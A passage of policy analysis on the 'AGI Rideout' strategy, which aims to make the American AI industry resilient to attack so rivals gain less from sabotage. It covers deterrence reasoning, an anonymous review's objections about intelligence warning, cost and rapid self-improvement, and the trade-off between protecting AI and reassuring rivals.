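If beliefs could change quickly, relying on the other variables would be safer. Frelinger and Mueller propose this in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. Its priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They want the American AI industry to be able to survive attacks, and the armed forces to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Washington would then have less to fear from coming second, and a rival would have less to gain from attacking.

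This approach does not require knowing what Beijing thinks, because it would make delaying American AI by force harder for a frightened government and a relaxed one alike. In the earlier example, an attack worth 20 became attractive once its downside fell to 10. If dispersed sites and spare capacity cut the attack's value by more than half, the government would hold back again, even though it still expected AI to be decisive.

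*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, reasonably objects that the RAND paper criticises the sabotage proposal MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet proposes a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. Spotting dangerous uses may be easier, since a new weapon usually needs factories, tests and troop training that spies can observe, while a better model may need none of these. But an AI hacking tool would give little more warning than the model itself.

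According to the review, the strategy would also probably not be cheap, because companies would have to pay for protected sites and duplicate equipment while competing to build the best models. Its most serious objection is that if AI began to improve itself fast enough, a country that had protected everything it owned might still fall hopelessly behind, without enough time to develop countermeasures.

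Mueller notes that a state cannot protect its AI as well as possible and also keep the peace by leaving it exposed, which would reassure rivals that they could stop a bid for dominance. For now, protection looks like the better choice for both countries, since neither government acts as if it expects the other to take over the world within a few years.
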